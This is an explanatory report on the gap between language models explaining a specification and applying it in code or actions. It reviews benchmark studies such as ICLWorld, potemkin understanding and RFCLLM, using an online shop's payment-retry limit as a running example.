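# Whether language models that understand a specification also apply it reliably

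## Understanding a specification and applying it

Programmers now give language models specifications, documents that set out how software must behave, and ask for code that follows them. A model can often summarise a specification well and then write code that violates it. How much a programmer can rely on a good summary depends on how often this happens and at which stage of the work.

In this report, a specification is a document that states how a system must behave. Examples include internet standards, a client's written requirements, the documentation of a software library and a company's written refund policy. Many working documents would not meet the stricter definition of *security specification* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which requires a complete, precise and verifiable document, often with procedures for checking that a system complies.

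A requirement is one statement in a specification that a program or an action can satisfy or violate. NIST, following an engineering standard, similarly defines it as a condition or capability that a system must have to satisfy an agreement, standard or specification. Some requirements are stricter than others. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines terms for these levels in the documents that specify the Internet's protocols. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD allows an exception if the programmer has understood and weighed the consequences, and MAY marks something optional. A model that treats a MUST as a SHOULD therefore allows exceptions that the specification does not.

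There are two ways to test a model on a requirement. In a comprehension test, the model summarises the requirement, explains it or answers questions about it. In an application test, the model writes code or takes actions that must satisfy the requirement. The tester judges the result, for example by running the program and checking what it does, and gives no credit for a good explanation of the code.

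Most of the code in question comes from coding agents, which are language models that read a repository (a project's collection of files), edit files and run commands in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's agent Codex. The surrounding software assembles a prompt from the user's request and standing instructions. The model reasons about the prompt and replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to print a file or run the tests. The software carries out the request, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A specification is also text in the prompt, alongside source code, error messages and everything else the agent has opened. The main product is usually the edited code, but Bolin notes that every turn also ends with a message to the user about what the agent did. This explanation is much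 quicker to read than the code changes.

### One sentence, three tests

Suppose an online shop's specification includes the requirement "A payment is attempted at most three times, counting the first attempt." The shop's program asks a payment service to charge a card, and if the request fails because a connection drops, the program tries again.

The first two tests measure comprehension. In the first, the model summarizes the specification. "The shop tries each payment no more than three times in total" would pass. In the second, the model must say how many more attempts the program may make after the first attempt and one further attempt have failed. The correct answer is one.

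The third test is an application test. The model writes the code, and the tester connects it to a stand-in payment service that refuses every request and counts them. A fourth request means failure. The stand-in has to refuse everything, because a program with the wrong limit behaves perfectly whenever one of the first three attempts goes through. (A program that gives up after a single attempt also satisfies the sentence. A shop that wants retries needs a second requirement to ask for them.)

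The summary "failed payments are retried up to three times" is wrong, although it keeps the subject, the number and the upper limit, and most programmers would use the word "retried". A retry is an attempt after the first, so three retries make four attempts in total. The last four words of the original sentence rule out that reading, but the summary omits them.

Working programmers also get this distinction wrong. Temporal's *Fixed Count of Retries*, a documentation page for software that runs long business processes, notes in its list of common pitfalls that a maximum of three attempts means one initial attempt and two retries. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has used both conventions under one name. According to *Retries*, a guide to AWS's Python library, the setting max_attempts = 3 produces three requests in total when it is set in a configuration file and four when a programmer passes it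 in a Config object. AWS added another setting, total_max_attempts, that always counts the first request. In *fix(util-retry): correct attempts count on StandardRetryStrategy*, the developer srchase (2023) corrected an error in how AWS's JavaScript library counted attempts.

### Four possible outcomes

A paired test consists of a comprehension test and an application test, given to the same model on the same rule. Each rule has four possible outcomes, shown here for the payment sentence.

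| Outcome | Model's answer to "how many attempts at most?" | What the model's program does |
|---|---|---|
| Explained and applied | three | stops by the third attempt |
| Explained only | three | makes a fourth attempt |
| Applied only | four | stops by the third attempt |
| Neither | four | makes a fourth attempt |

The most important outcome here is "explained only", where the model explains the rule correctly but breaks it, because the correct explanation gives readers a reason to stop checking. If the model fails both tests, a reader who knows the specification can catch the error in the explanation.

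Models do not always apply what they can correctly state. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), an agent playing poker correctly restated its rule, which was to raise if the estimated chance of winning exceeded the pot odds (roughly, the price of staying in the hand) by more than 0.05. It put the chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, so the rule called for a raise, but the agent overrode it because the hand had "marginal strength". *When Talk Isn't Code* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models which security checks a program for looking up Internet addresses needs. Thirteen named a particular check against forged replies, but all 42 programs that the 14 models wrote lacked it. This failure is milder than it sounds, because the specification the models worked from did not mention the check, so they broke no written requirement.

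"Applied only" can easily occur. One of AWS's retry modes has a default limit of three attempts, including the first. If a model misinterprets the rule as allowing three retries but leaves that default unchanged, its program complies by luck. If someone then asks the same model to change the limit to five, the program will no longer comply.

The comprehension–application gap is a model's score on the comprehension test minus its score on the application test. The gap can be zero even when the model violates requirements it explained correctly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model explains and applies 70 requirements out of 100, explains 15 more without applying them, and applies the last 15 without explaining them. It scores 85 on both tests, so the gap is zero, but it has violated 15 requirements it could explain. In general, the gap equals the "explained only" share minus the "applied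 only" share. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) sorts agents' outputs into four cells (both, explained only, applied only and neither) and computes this difference. The difference shows which mismatch is more common, but the separate shares are needed to show how common each one is. One can be much more common than the other. In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents identified the rule and then failed the task in 53 to 69 percent of cases, and succeeded after a wrong answer in at most 6 percent, though an agent can fail those tasks by mishandling a robot arm as well as by ignoring the rule.

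### What a correct explanation is evidence of

Examiners and interviewers often judge candidates by their explanations, since a candidate who explains the payment limit correctly will probably code it correctly. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out why this inference works for people.

Mancoridis and colleagues start from all the strings of text relevant to a concept. An interpretation is a function *f* that assigns each string a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it does not. The correct interpretation is *f\**. The interpretations that people actually hold form a set *F*ₕ, which is small because human misunderstandings have structure. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has 5-8-5 syllables gets every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore eliminate all the wrong functions in the set.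 Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal collection of such questions a keystone. Any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f\** on the keystone is *f\**.

The payment sentence is consistent with this. A person who misreads "attempts" as "retries" will answer "four" when asked for the maximum, and will write a program that makes four attempts. Both errors come from the same misreading, so the answer "three" rules out the misreading and the faulty program it would produce.

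For a model, the same step needs a further premise about *F*ₗ, the set of interpretations that language models can have. Mancoridis and colleagues prove that keystones work for models if *F*ₗ equals *F*ₕ. A weaker premise would be enough, namely that no wrong interpretation in *F*ₗ passes the keystone, but even this needs evidence that experience with examining people does not provide. Where the premise fails, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still hold a wrong interpretation, which the paper calls potemkin understanding. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme.

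*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of psychological testing. Test designers calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, that does not include language models. The trait the test measures in people may not carry over to models either. A model can still get a score, but nobody knows what that score predicts about its behaviour until somebody validates the test again for models.

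One objection is that a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding, even in people. Few teachers would conclude that a student understands the quadratic formula before seeing the student use it a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this and simulated stricter keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications of examples. Performance on further questions improved only modestly. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result doesn't show how large the problem is today, but it does suggest that asking a model more questions before trusting it to apply a concept helps only a little.

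A second objection, which seems more serious, is that people also make slips. A programmer can explain the payment limit perfectly and still type "less than or equal to" where "less than" belongs. The framework cannot represent such a slip, because it describes a person by a single function, and a slip is a failure to carry out a function the person has. So the inference from explanation to competence was never certain, even for people. It rests on long experience of how people who explain a rule well go on to apply it, and on colleagues who review the work anyway. For models, that experience has to come from paired tests on the kind of rule and task at issue.

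The kind of task matters because some of the best-known failures occur when models carry out a procedure themselves. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models that can explain how to compare decimals but are unreliable at comparing 9.9 with 9.11. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a "knowing-doing gap" when a model writes a correct algorithm as a program but does not follow it when asked to solve the problem directly. The survey proposes letting an ordinary interpreter run the program. Coding agents already work this way, so this evidence applies poorly to coding. It applies better to an agent that follows a written policy by making each decision itself, such as one that approves refunds.

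### When one violation outweighs the rest

Here, a task is consequential when violating one requirement can do more harm than satisfying all the others does good. Payments are a good example. Temporal notes that each attempt may incur a fee, and that without a cap a single stuck process can cost orders of magnitude more than anyone meant to spend. Worse, an attempt that seems to have failed may have charged the card and lost only the reply, so the next attempt charges the customer again.

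Suppose, again with invented figures, that the shop gains $1 from each payment it handles correctly and loses $99 on each one it gets wrong, counting the refund, the complaint and the customer who leaves. If the shop gets a share *p* of payments wrong, its average result per payment is (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 99, or 1 − 100*p* dollars. It breaks even at an error rate of 1 percent. Even at 98 percent correct, it loses an average of $1 per payment.

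Averages over requirements are misleading in the same way. A program that satisfies 19 of 20 requirements scores 95 percent whether the missing one concerns the colour of a button or the limit on charges. Bradner asked authors to reserve words like MUST for what systems need to work together or to limit harm. His example of limiting harm was a cap on retransmissions, which is similar to the limit on charges. He also warned that the effects on security of ignoring a MUST "may be very subtle", and that most people who implement a specification lack the experience that went into it. A programmer or a model may therefore break a rule whose purpose is not obvious.

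### From document to change

Application can fail at several points between the document and the finished change. The agent may misread a limit of three payment attempts as three retries, which allows four attempts. It may read the limit correctly but follow its learned prior, the pattern its training data has led it to expect, and write a retry loop common in other projects. The agent must also decide what the specification leaves open, such as whether the limit covers refunds or starts afresh when a customer presses "pay" again. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) found that every genuine deviation from a prose rule occurred where the rule did not state which inputs it covered and the model drew the boundary differently from the rule's author. Code that respects the limit can still break one of the project's design decisions, such as sending every payment through one module. The rule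 can also get lost during a long task. Codex, as Bolin explains, replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it grows past a threshold. Finally, tests may miss an error because the agent often writes them as well as the code, so a misreading that allows four attempts can also lead to tests that expect four.

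## Asking a model about a rule, then having it act on the rule

In a paired test of the payment limit, the tester could put the specification into a conversation with a model and then make two copies of the conversation. In one copy, the tester asks how many more attempts the program may make after two have failed. In the other, the model writes the program, and the tester runs it against the stand-in payment service. The tester then repeats this with many other rules and counts how often each of the four possible outcomes occurs.

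The separate copies matter because asking a model about a rule can change the behaviour that the tester wants to predict. A model that has just written "one more attempt" has the right number in its context when it starts on the code, which it would not have in ordinary work. If the question comes after the code, the model could take the answer from its own program.

### What else can produce a gap

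If a model answers 90 percent of the questions correctly but satisfies only 60 percent of the rules in its code, it may be failing to apply a third of what it understands. Several other things can produce the same numbers.

Guessing raises the score on a multiple-choice quiz. A model that knows a share *g* of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores *g* + (1 − *g*)/*k* on average, where *k* is the number of options per question. With four options, a model that knows 60 percent of the answers scores about 70 percent. Random code almost never satisfies a requirement, so the application score gets no similar boost, and in this example guessing accounts for about ten points of the gap between the two scores.

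The job may also be hard for reasons unrelated to the rule. An agent can identify the right refund but click on the wrong row, and a program can stay within the payment limit but crash while reading the card number. To measure this, the tester needs to have the agent do the same job on the same screens without the rule, and check only whether the job gets done. If the agent fails just as often without the rule, its failures with the rule are little evidence that it has trouble applying it.

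Then there is the number of steps. A quiz usually has one question per rule, but a job may apply the rule many times. If an agent gets each step right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it completes *n* steps with probability *q*ⁿ. An agent that is right 95 percent of the time, whether it is answering or acting, completes ten steps in a row only 60 percent of the time. A paired test would show a gap of 35 points in an agent that applies the rule exactly as well as it explains it. (Long tasks also have problems of their own, such as agents that write a rule in their notes and later break it.)

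A model can comply with a rule through luck or habit, which hides its failure to apply the rule. For example, a program that keeps AWS's default limit can comply by accident. Running the same task without the rule as a control shows how often this happens. Some tests also give familiar programming symbols new meanings, so that habit produces the wrong result.

### Defining a concept and then using it

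The keystone argument of Mancoridis and colleagues implies that a person who can define a concept can also use it. They tested whether the same holds for models. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2 percent.

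Each model then had to apply the concept in three tasks. In classification, it judged whether an example fitted the concept. The examples included poems, some from competitions held after the models' training data ended; games supplied by doctoral students in economics; and posts, labelled by psychologists, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In generation, the model had to produce a new example under extra constraints, such as a text about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity". In editing, it had to change an example so that the example fitted the concept or no longer did, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section.

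Mancoridis and colleagues define the potemkin rate as the share of questions a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. The rates they report use more than one scale.

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | 27.5 percent |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40 percent |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40 percent |

The figure for classification is twice the error rate, or 2 × (1 − accuracy), so a coin flip scores 1. One objection is that this makes failure look twice as common as it was. A score of 0.55 means the models were wrong 27.5% of the time, but readers could easily take it to mean more than half.

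Doubling the error rate estimates how often a model was guessing. With two options, a model that knows a share *g* of the answers and guesses the rest gets (1 − *g*)/2 of them wrong. Twice that is 1 − *g*, the share it guessed. This assumes that all mistakes are guesses, so doubling exaggerates the problem if a model gets questions wrong because of a fixed misconception. The plain error rate doesn't depend on this assumption, and 27.5 percent is still high for concepts the models had just defined correctly.

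The 40 percent figure for generation has a different weakness, because some of the tasks are hard in themselves. One game theory task asks for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing), sometimes with the added condition that no number repeats. A model can understand Pareto optimality and still make mistakes filling in nine pairs of numbers. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of the generation or editing tasks on psychological biases. Plenty of economics students would probably struggle with that table too, though Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understand the concepts would not make such mistakes. They did not give the tasks to people for comparison.

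Some of the classification errors may not be errors. All seven models did worse on psychological biases than on game theory. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for example, had a plain error rate of 41 percent on psychological biases and 9 percent on game theory. Anyone can calculate whether a game has a certain property, but whether a stranger's post shows catastrophizing is partly a matter of opinion, which three psychologists settled by majority vote.

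These rates count each question separately, so errors do not compound. But in the simulation with stricter keystones, described in the previous section, Mancoridis and colleagues credited a model with understanding a concept if it answered ten further questions correctly. A model that is right 90 percent of the time gets ten in a row only 35 percent of the time, so the weak results in that simulation partly reflect a demanding standard.

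Mancoridis and colleagues also had models check their own work, which avoids disputes over labels. Nine models wrote examples and deliberate non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, each model judged whether its own text fitted the concept. On average, the judgement contradicted the model's original intention 11 percent of the time (0.22 after doubling). The figure was 32 percent for GPT-4o and about 1.5 percent for o3-mini, an early reasoning model. A contradiction means the model made a mistake either in writing the text or in judging it.

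Another version of the self-check started from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. When a model answered a question correctly, it wrote and answered five related questions. It then wrote a second version of each answer with a subtle error, and graded both versions. The grade differed from the expected one in 31 percent of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues report this as 0.62, again after doubling, and call it a lower bound because a model that approves its own wrong answer is not counted. Their argument shows that every unexpected grade involves a mistake somewhere, which supports a lower bound of 31 percent at most. The doubled figure again depends on the assumption about guessing. A mistake on a related question also need not come from misunderstanding the original concept. The model o3-mini, which almost never contradicted itself about its own examples, gave an unexpected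 grade 33 percent of the time here, so the two self-checks probably measure different things.

These results are also limited as evidence about specifications. The models defined haikus and the sunk cost fallacy from memory, since both had appeared many times in their training data, but a client's requirements are new to the model and often arbitrary.

### One task under three rules

ICLWorld, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, gives agents rules that they could not have learned in advance. Of its 160 tasks, 110 take place on websites or a desktop computer and 50 use a simulated two-armed robot. Each task has three versions of its rule. In one task, the agent rewrites draft messages to three customers. Version A requires a lowercase first letter followed by capitals, version B requires the reverse, and version C requires a capital at the start of every word. The goal and the starting screen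 stay the same, so an agent that acts from habit can satisfy at most one version. A program checks the final state, for example by reading the messages the agent sent.

The agent receives the rule either as text or as a video of a person following it. The video does not state the rule, so the agent has to infer it. Before its first action, the agent answers a multiple-choice question about the rule in a separate branch of the conversation. The branch where the agent carries out the task never includes that answer.

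Liu and colleagues paired questions with runs on 54 of the tasks, using video and all three versions of each rule. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, their percentages correspond to these counts. The runs without a rule only cover version C.

| | Correct answers about the rule | Successful runs | Successful runs without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 108 of 111 (97.3%) | 64 of 111 (57.7%) | 2 of 37 (5.4%) |
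| Robot use | 50 of 51 (98.0%) | 10 of 51 (19.6%) | 0 of 17 (0%) |

The last column shows that Astra succeeded 28 times on the same 37 computer tasks after watching a video of version C, compared with twice without a rule. It had clearly learned the rule from the video and acted on it. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well when Liu and colleagues moved the task to an application with a different layout, so Astra was not just copying what it saw. The four weaker models relied more on imitation. Their success rate on 13 easy computer tasks fell from 84.6 to 46.2 percent when the task used different data from the video.

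Guessing cannot explain much of the gap either. Liu and colleagues do not state how many options each question had, but even if each had only two, a score of 97.3 percent would mean that Astra knew about 94.6 percent of the answers.

Execution is a much bigger problem, especially for the robot. The agent sees the table through cameras and moves each arm by choosing directions and distances. In one run, Astra correctly identified the order in which to load four coloured blocks into a box and picked up the right block first. The block did not settle into place, and Astra gave up after several attempts to grasp it again. Astra gave up in 76 percent of its failed robot runs, which suggests that it usually knew the job was unfinished. These runs show that robot arms are hard to control through a screen, but they are poor evidence that Astra disregards rules it understands.

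The computer tasks are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues graded their difficulty by the work involved, independently of the rule. With version C given as text, Astra succeeded on 88.9 percent of the easy tasks and 51.4 percent of the hard ones, where the rule governs one part of a job that spans several applications. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 97.2 percent on the easy tasks to 59.5 percent on the hard ones. The best agents nearly always do what the rule requires when the job is short. Small error rates compounding over many steps could alone produce a drop this large. If a task had 20 independent steps (an invented number) and Astra got each one right as often as it answered the quiz correctly, it would finish 58 percent of its runs, almost exactly its actual rate.

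Still, the rule affects how often the model succeeds. On the same 37 tasks with the same starting screens, Astra succeeded 18 times under version A, 18 times under version B and 28 times under version C. General difficulty with using a mouse would affect all three versions, so it doesn't readily explain the difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that some rules fit a model's existing habits better than others, or that the screen offers more hints for some rules.

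Partial credit helps a little in separating the causes of failure. Under version C, 27 percent of Astra's failed runs on the full set of computer tasks earned some. On medium and hard tasks, an agent gets this credit if it carries out the step governed by the rule but fails elsewhere. In the remaining failed runs, the agent sometimes broke the rule and sometimes never reached that step, so the number of violations is unknown. The runs without a rule do not settle the question, because the checking program still required the hidden rule, so they measure how often the agent met that requirement by chance. A comparison run that checked only whether the agent finished the job would show how much of the gap comes from the difficulty of the work itself.

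Astra solved 14 of the 37 computer tasks, or 37.8 percent, under all three versions of the rule. If its successes under the three versions were unrelated, it would have done so on about 18 percent of the tasks. The highest possible figure was 48.6 percent, its success rate under each of versions A and B. The result is closer to this maximum, so Astra tended to fail on the same tasks whichever rule applied, as one would expect if much of the difficulty lies in the tasks. For somebody who wants to change a rule and have the agent follow the new one, 37.8 percent is more relevant than the 75.7 percent that a test with version C alone would have given.

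### What a right answer is worth

Suppose Astra has just answered the question about a computer task correctly. The chance that it will now complete the task is

P(success | right answer) = P(success and right answer) / P(right answer).

The numerator cannot be larger than the overall success rate, and it equals that rate only if every success followed a right answer. So the chance of success after a right answer is at most 57.7/97.3, or about 59 percent. That is less than two points above the best estimate before the question, 57.7 percent. A right answer may even lower the estimate. If all three runs with wrong answers had succeeded, the success rate after a right answer would be 61 out of 108, or 56.5 percent. For the robot, a right answer raises the estimate from 19.6 percent to at most 20 percent.

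The quiz is also a poor way to screen out failed runs. Astra failed 47 of the 111 computer runs, and a tester who rejected every run with a wrong quiz answer would have caught at most three of those failures.

This happens because the quiz is so easy for Astra. A right answer can multiply the estimated chance of success by at most 1/P(right answer), which is 1.03 here. If Astra had passed a harder quiz only 65 percent of the time, with the same success rate on the tasks, a right answer could have raised the estimate to as much as 89 percent. A programmer would therefore learn more by asking about a difficult case than by asking for a summary, provided that the model tends to get the question wrong when it will get the work wrong. Not every hard question meets this condition. For example, a harder question about the colours of blocks would not have revealed that Astra could not fit a block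 into a box.

### When acting is as easy as answering

A test can rule out clumsiness by making the action trivial. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used a gambling task in which the model only has to name a button. Each button gives random rewards around a fixed average unknown to the model. The model has 50 turns to collect as much as it can, so it must balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

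A standard rule for this problem is the upper confidence bound. For each button, the player takes the average payout so far and adds a bonus that shrinks with each press of that button. The player then presses the button with the highest total. In one example from the paper, the red button has averaged 1.13 over three presses and the green button 0.54 over four. The bonus is the square root of one divided by the number of presses, so red scores 1.13 + 0.58 = 1.71 and green scores 0.54 + 0.50 = 1.04. The player would try any button they had never pressed before pressing either of these.

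Schmied and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, an open model from 2024, write out this rule, calculate the scores and then act on them in 64 games. Its calculations gave the right button 87 percent of the time. Even when the calculation was right, the model chose that button in only 21 percent of cases, and in 58 percent it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction puts this at 64 percent). As the paper defines them, these two choices differ only while some button remains untried, so the model often worked out that it should try a new button and then chose one it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues call this the "knowing–doing gap", a term from earlier research.

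This is stronger evidence of a failure to apply a rule than either the payoff tables or the robot runs. The model calculated the scores itself, so guessing played little part. Each action required one calculation, and naming a button takes no skill. When the Gemma models reasoned about the game without this rule, they tended to settle early on a few buttons, and the 27B model tried only about 65 percent of the buttons when there were ten. The same habit seems to have overridden the rule.

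However, the evidence comes from a single family of small and medium-sized models that are now old. Fairly simple remedies also reduced the habit. When Schmied and colleagues made the agent try every button at the start, Gemma 2 27B played almost as well as the algorithm. A Gemma model trained on records of the algorithm in use reached a similar level.

Models that reason before they act can be much better at acting on their own judgments. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares the tools a model judges a task to need with the tools it calls when working on the task. On 310 tasks that require tools, such as those that depend on live data, the standard version of Qwen3-235B judged correctly but acted wrongly in 43.9 percent of cases. It judged wrongly but acted correctly in 1.3 percent, so its judgments were correct 42.6 points more often than its actions. For the version that reasons first,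 the shares were 4.3 and 2.4 percent, and the gap was 2.0 points. That version both judged and acted correctly on 92 percent of the tasks.

Reasoning does not always have this effect. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons first, had a gap of 44.5 points on the same tasks. When the right choice was to use no tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning recognised this but called one anyway in 42 percent of cases. These calls were wasteful, but nobody had told the model to avoid unnecessary tools. The benchmark measures whether models act on their own judgement, which is related to following a specification but less strict.

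The question and the action at least match closely here, because both concern the same list of tools. On tasks that mixed steps requiring a tool with steps that did not, GPT-4o had no gap between its judgments and its actions, although both were wrong on 89 percent of the tasks.

Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, tackled the problem of task difficulty in another way, by working out how well an agent could have done with the same information. Four recent models managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. With each weekly order, they wrote down what they thought was going wrong, such as congestion at a port or a failing supplier. A score of 0 matches a simple restocking rule that ignores all warning signs. A score of 1 matches a program that sees the same weekly reports as the model, estimates the hidden problems and picks the cheapest response from a short list. (The comparison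 still favours the program somewhat, because it knows the true odds of each problem, while the models get only a description in words.)

All four models identified between 84 and 88 percent of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. Two of them did worse than the simple rule, although they identified problems slightly faster than the other two. After diagnosing a problem correctly, the models still had to decide how much to order and how much to pay for faster shipping, and the instructions contained no advice on strategy. In the weeks they had diagnosed correctly, the two low scorers ran out of stock less often than the other two. From their records, they appear to have spent more on avoiding shortages than the shortages would have cost.

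## Misreading a single sentence

A model can misread a rule before it starts to apply it, by taking a sentence to mean something its wording rules out. Choosing one of several meanings that an ambiguous sentence allows is not a misreading, though a program can fail a test for either reason.

The table shows common kinds of misreading, with examples from an invented specification for the online shop.

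| Error | Requirement | What the faulty program does |
|---|---|---|
| Lost exception | Refund any unopened item within 30 days, except gift cards. | Refunds gift cards |
| Count that leaves out the first item | A payment is attempted at most three times, counting the first attempt. | Makes a fourth attempt |
| Condition attached to the wrong clause | Email every customer a receipt and, if the order exceeds $500, phone them as well. | Emails receipts only for orders over $500 |
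| Reversed order | Charge the card after reserving the stock. | Charges the card first |
| Reversed sign | A positive balance means that the shop owes the customer money. | Bills customers who have a positive balance |
| "May" read as "must" | The customer may leave a phone number. | Rejects orders without a phone number |
| Definition in another section | Cancel unpaid orders after two days. (Section 1 defines a day as a working day.) | Cancels Friday's orders on Sunday |

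Some of these errors are easy to notice. If the shop bills everyone it owes money to, customers will complain on the first day. The gift card error is harder to notice because it affects only one product, and so is the error about working days, which shows up only around weekends and holidays. A misreading is hardest to find when it gives the same result as the correct reading in nearly every ordinary case.

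### The payment limit in code

The payment sentence is a good example. Here is a program that follows the correct reading. The function `charge` contacts the payment service and returns True if the payment goes through.

```python
def pay(card, amount):
    for attempt in range(3):
        if charge(card, amount):
            return True
    return False
```

A model that reads "three attempts" as "three retries" could write this instead:

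```python
def pay(card, amount):
    if charge(card, amount):
        return True
    for retry in range(3):
        if charge(card, amount):
            return True
    return False
```

The two programs differ only after three failures in a row, when the first gives up and the second tries again.

A programmer might write three tests for this function: one where the payment succeeds immediately, one where it succeeds after a failure, and one where the service is down. Both programs pass all three if the last test only checks that the function returns False, even though that test produces three failures in a row. To distinguish the programs, the tester would have to count the requests as well, or have the stand-in service accept the fourth one. If the fourth request is accepted, the faulty program charges a card when it should already have given up.

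Random testing is unlikely to help. If each attempt independently fails 5 percent of the time, three failures in a row happen once in 8,000 payments, so a test of 1,000 simulated payments has about a 12 percent chance of including one. Real failures tend to cluster, for example during an outage, so the shop may see no problem for months and then send a fourth request for every payment on the same afternoon.

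The error is even harder to spot when a summary repeats it. A reviewer who compares the faulty program with the summary "failed payments are retried up to three times" will find that they match.

Established software contains similar errors. *Validating Network Protocol Parsers with Traceable RFC Document Interpretation* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that read network messages. The standard for Babel, a protocol that routers use to find paths through a network, forbids router identifiers that are all zeroes or all ones. Several Babel programs did not check for this. Their programmers may have misread the sentence or forgotten it. Comparing two programs for the same protocol is a common way to find bugs, but it misses any bug they share. Zheng and colleagues instead sent pairs of messages that were identical except for one field, which obeyed the rule in one message and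 broke it in the other. A program that accepts both messages does not enforce the rule.

### When the likely meaning replaces the written one

People sometimes take "The cocktail blended the bartender" to mean that the bartender blended the cocktail, and they do this more often when they have something else to think about. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) tests whether language models do the same. Its prompts mix the words of a sentence with an addition problem, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender", and then ask a yes-or-no question about who blended what. In one condition the model also had to do the addition. In another it could ignore the numbers, and in a third it saw the plain sentence.

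In four of the six types of sentence, three of the seven models (GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini) tended to do worse on implausible sentences when they also had to solve the additions. The drop was small for o3-mini and o4-mini, which stayed close to 100 percent. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, the jumbled text alone caused errors, and solving the additions made no clear difference. Emura and Sugawara attribute the effect in the first three models to limited processing resources, similar to human working memory. A simpler explanation may be that these models had to write out their sums between reading the sentence and answering the question.

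The three models did worst on sentences whose main words, taken in order, describe a normal event. For example, "The chef sent the friend to the gift" becomes chef, send, friend, gift if a reader skips the small words. The requirement "Charge the card after reserving the stock" can be misread in the same way. Without "after", it becomes charge, card, reserve, stock, which puts the steps in the wrong order.

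The study is only weak evidence about coding agents. Real specifications don't have sums between the words. The test sentences were absurd, whereas a fourth payment attempt is plausible. The models answered questions but wrote no code. The result is a good reason to test requirements that go against what a model expects, and to test them while the model has other work to do, but it cannot show how often an agent would misread one.

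### Internet standards as state machines

*RFCLLM* (Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested how well models understand the documents that define 16 internet protocols, including those for email and file transfer. It represented each protocol as a state machine, which lists the states a program can be in and what moves it between them. In the shop, a payment that has failed twice is in one state. If it fails again, the correct machine moves it to "given up", while a machine built from the misreading moves it to "failed three times" and sends another request.

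Each transition has the form ⟨*s*, *γ*, *s′*, *A′*⟩. In state *s*, if condition *γ* holds, the program moves to state *s′* and performs the actions *A′*. One of the researchers built the machines. Some standards already contained a diagram or a table of transitions. For most of the others, the researcher checked and corrected machines from an earlier dataset against the text. The 16 machines have 118 states and 334 transitions, which supply the correct answers to four types of question:

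- **Next step:** given a state and a condition, what is the next state, and what does the program do?
- **Condition:** given a state and the next state, which conditions cause the move?
- **Previous state:** given a condition and the resulting state, where could the program have been before?
- **Paths:** given two states, what are all the routes from one to the other that visit no state twice?

The paper gives a total of 1,482 questions. That total includes 118 questions about the next step, but the paper's list of protocols has one such question for each of the 334 transitions, which would make the total 1,698.

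Eight models answered the questions under four conditions. They received the finished table of transitions, passages a researcher picked from the standard, passages ChatGPT picked, or no text. The table below leaves out the results for ChatGPT's passages. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers with the table of transitions, the researcher's passages and no text, in that order. The "next step" scores average the results for the state, the actions and both together.

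| Model | Next step | Condition | Previous state | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 94 / 43 / 25 | 69 / 23 / 11 | 46 / 14 / 9 | 14 / 3 / 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 93 / 41 / 30 | 90 / 19 / 9 | 64 / 30 / 14 | 60 / 28 / 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 / 50 / 33 | 87 / 19 / 7 | 71 / 32 / 20 | 57 / 19 / 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 / 55 / 41 | 76 / 25 / 20 | 74 / 46 / 36 | 81 / 27 / 25 |
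| Grok 3 mini | 95 / 55 / 40 | 92 / 26 / 21 | 86 / 45 / 35 | 82 / 25 / 19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 / 56 / 43 | 89 / 23 / 14 | 86 / 55 / 41 | 78 / 32 / 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 / 55 / 45 | 92 / 29 / 22 | 86 / 51 / 36 | 70 / 26 / 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 / 59 / 48 | 92 / 28 / 24 | 83 / 52 / 39 | 79 / 26 / 19 |

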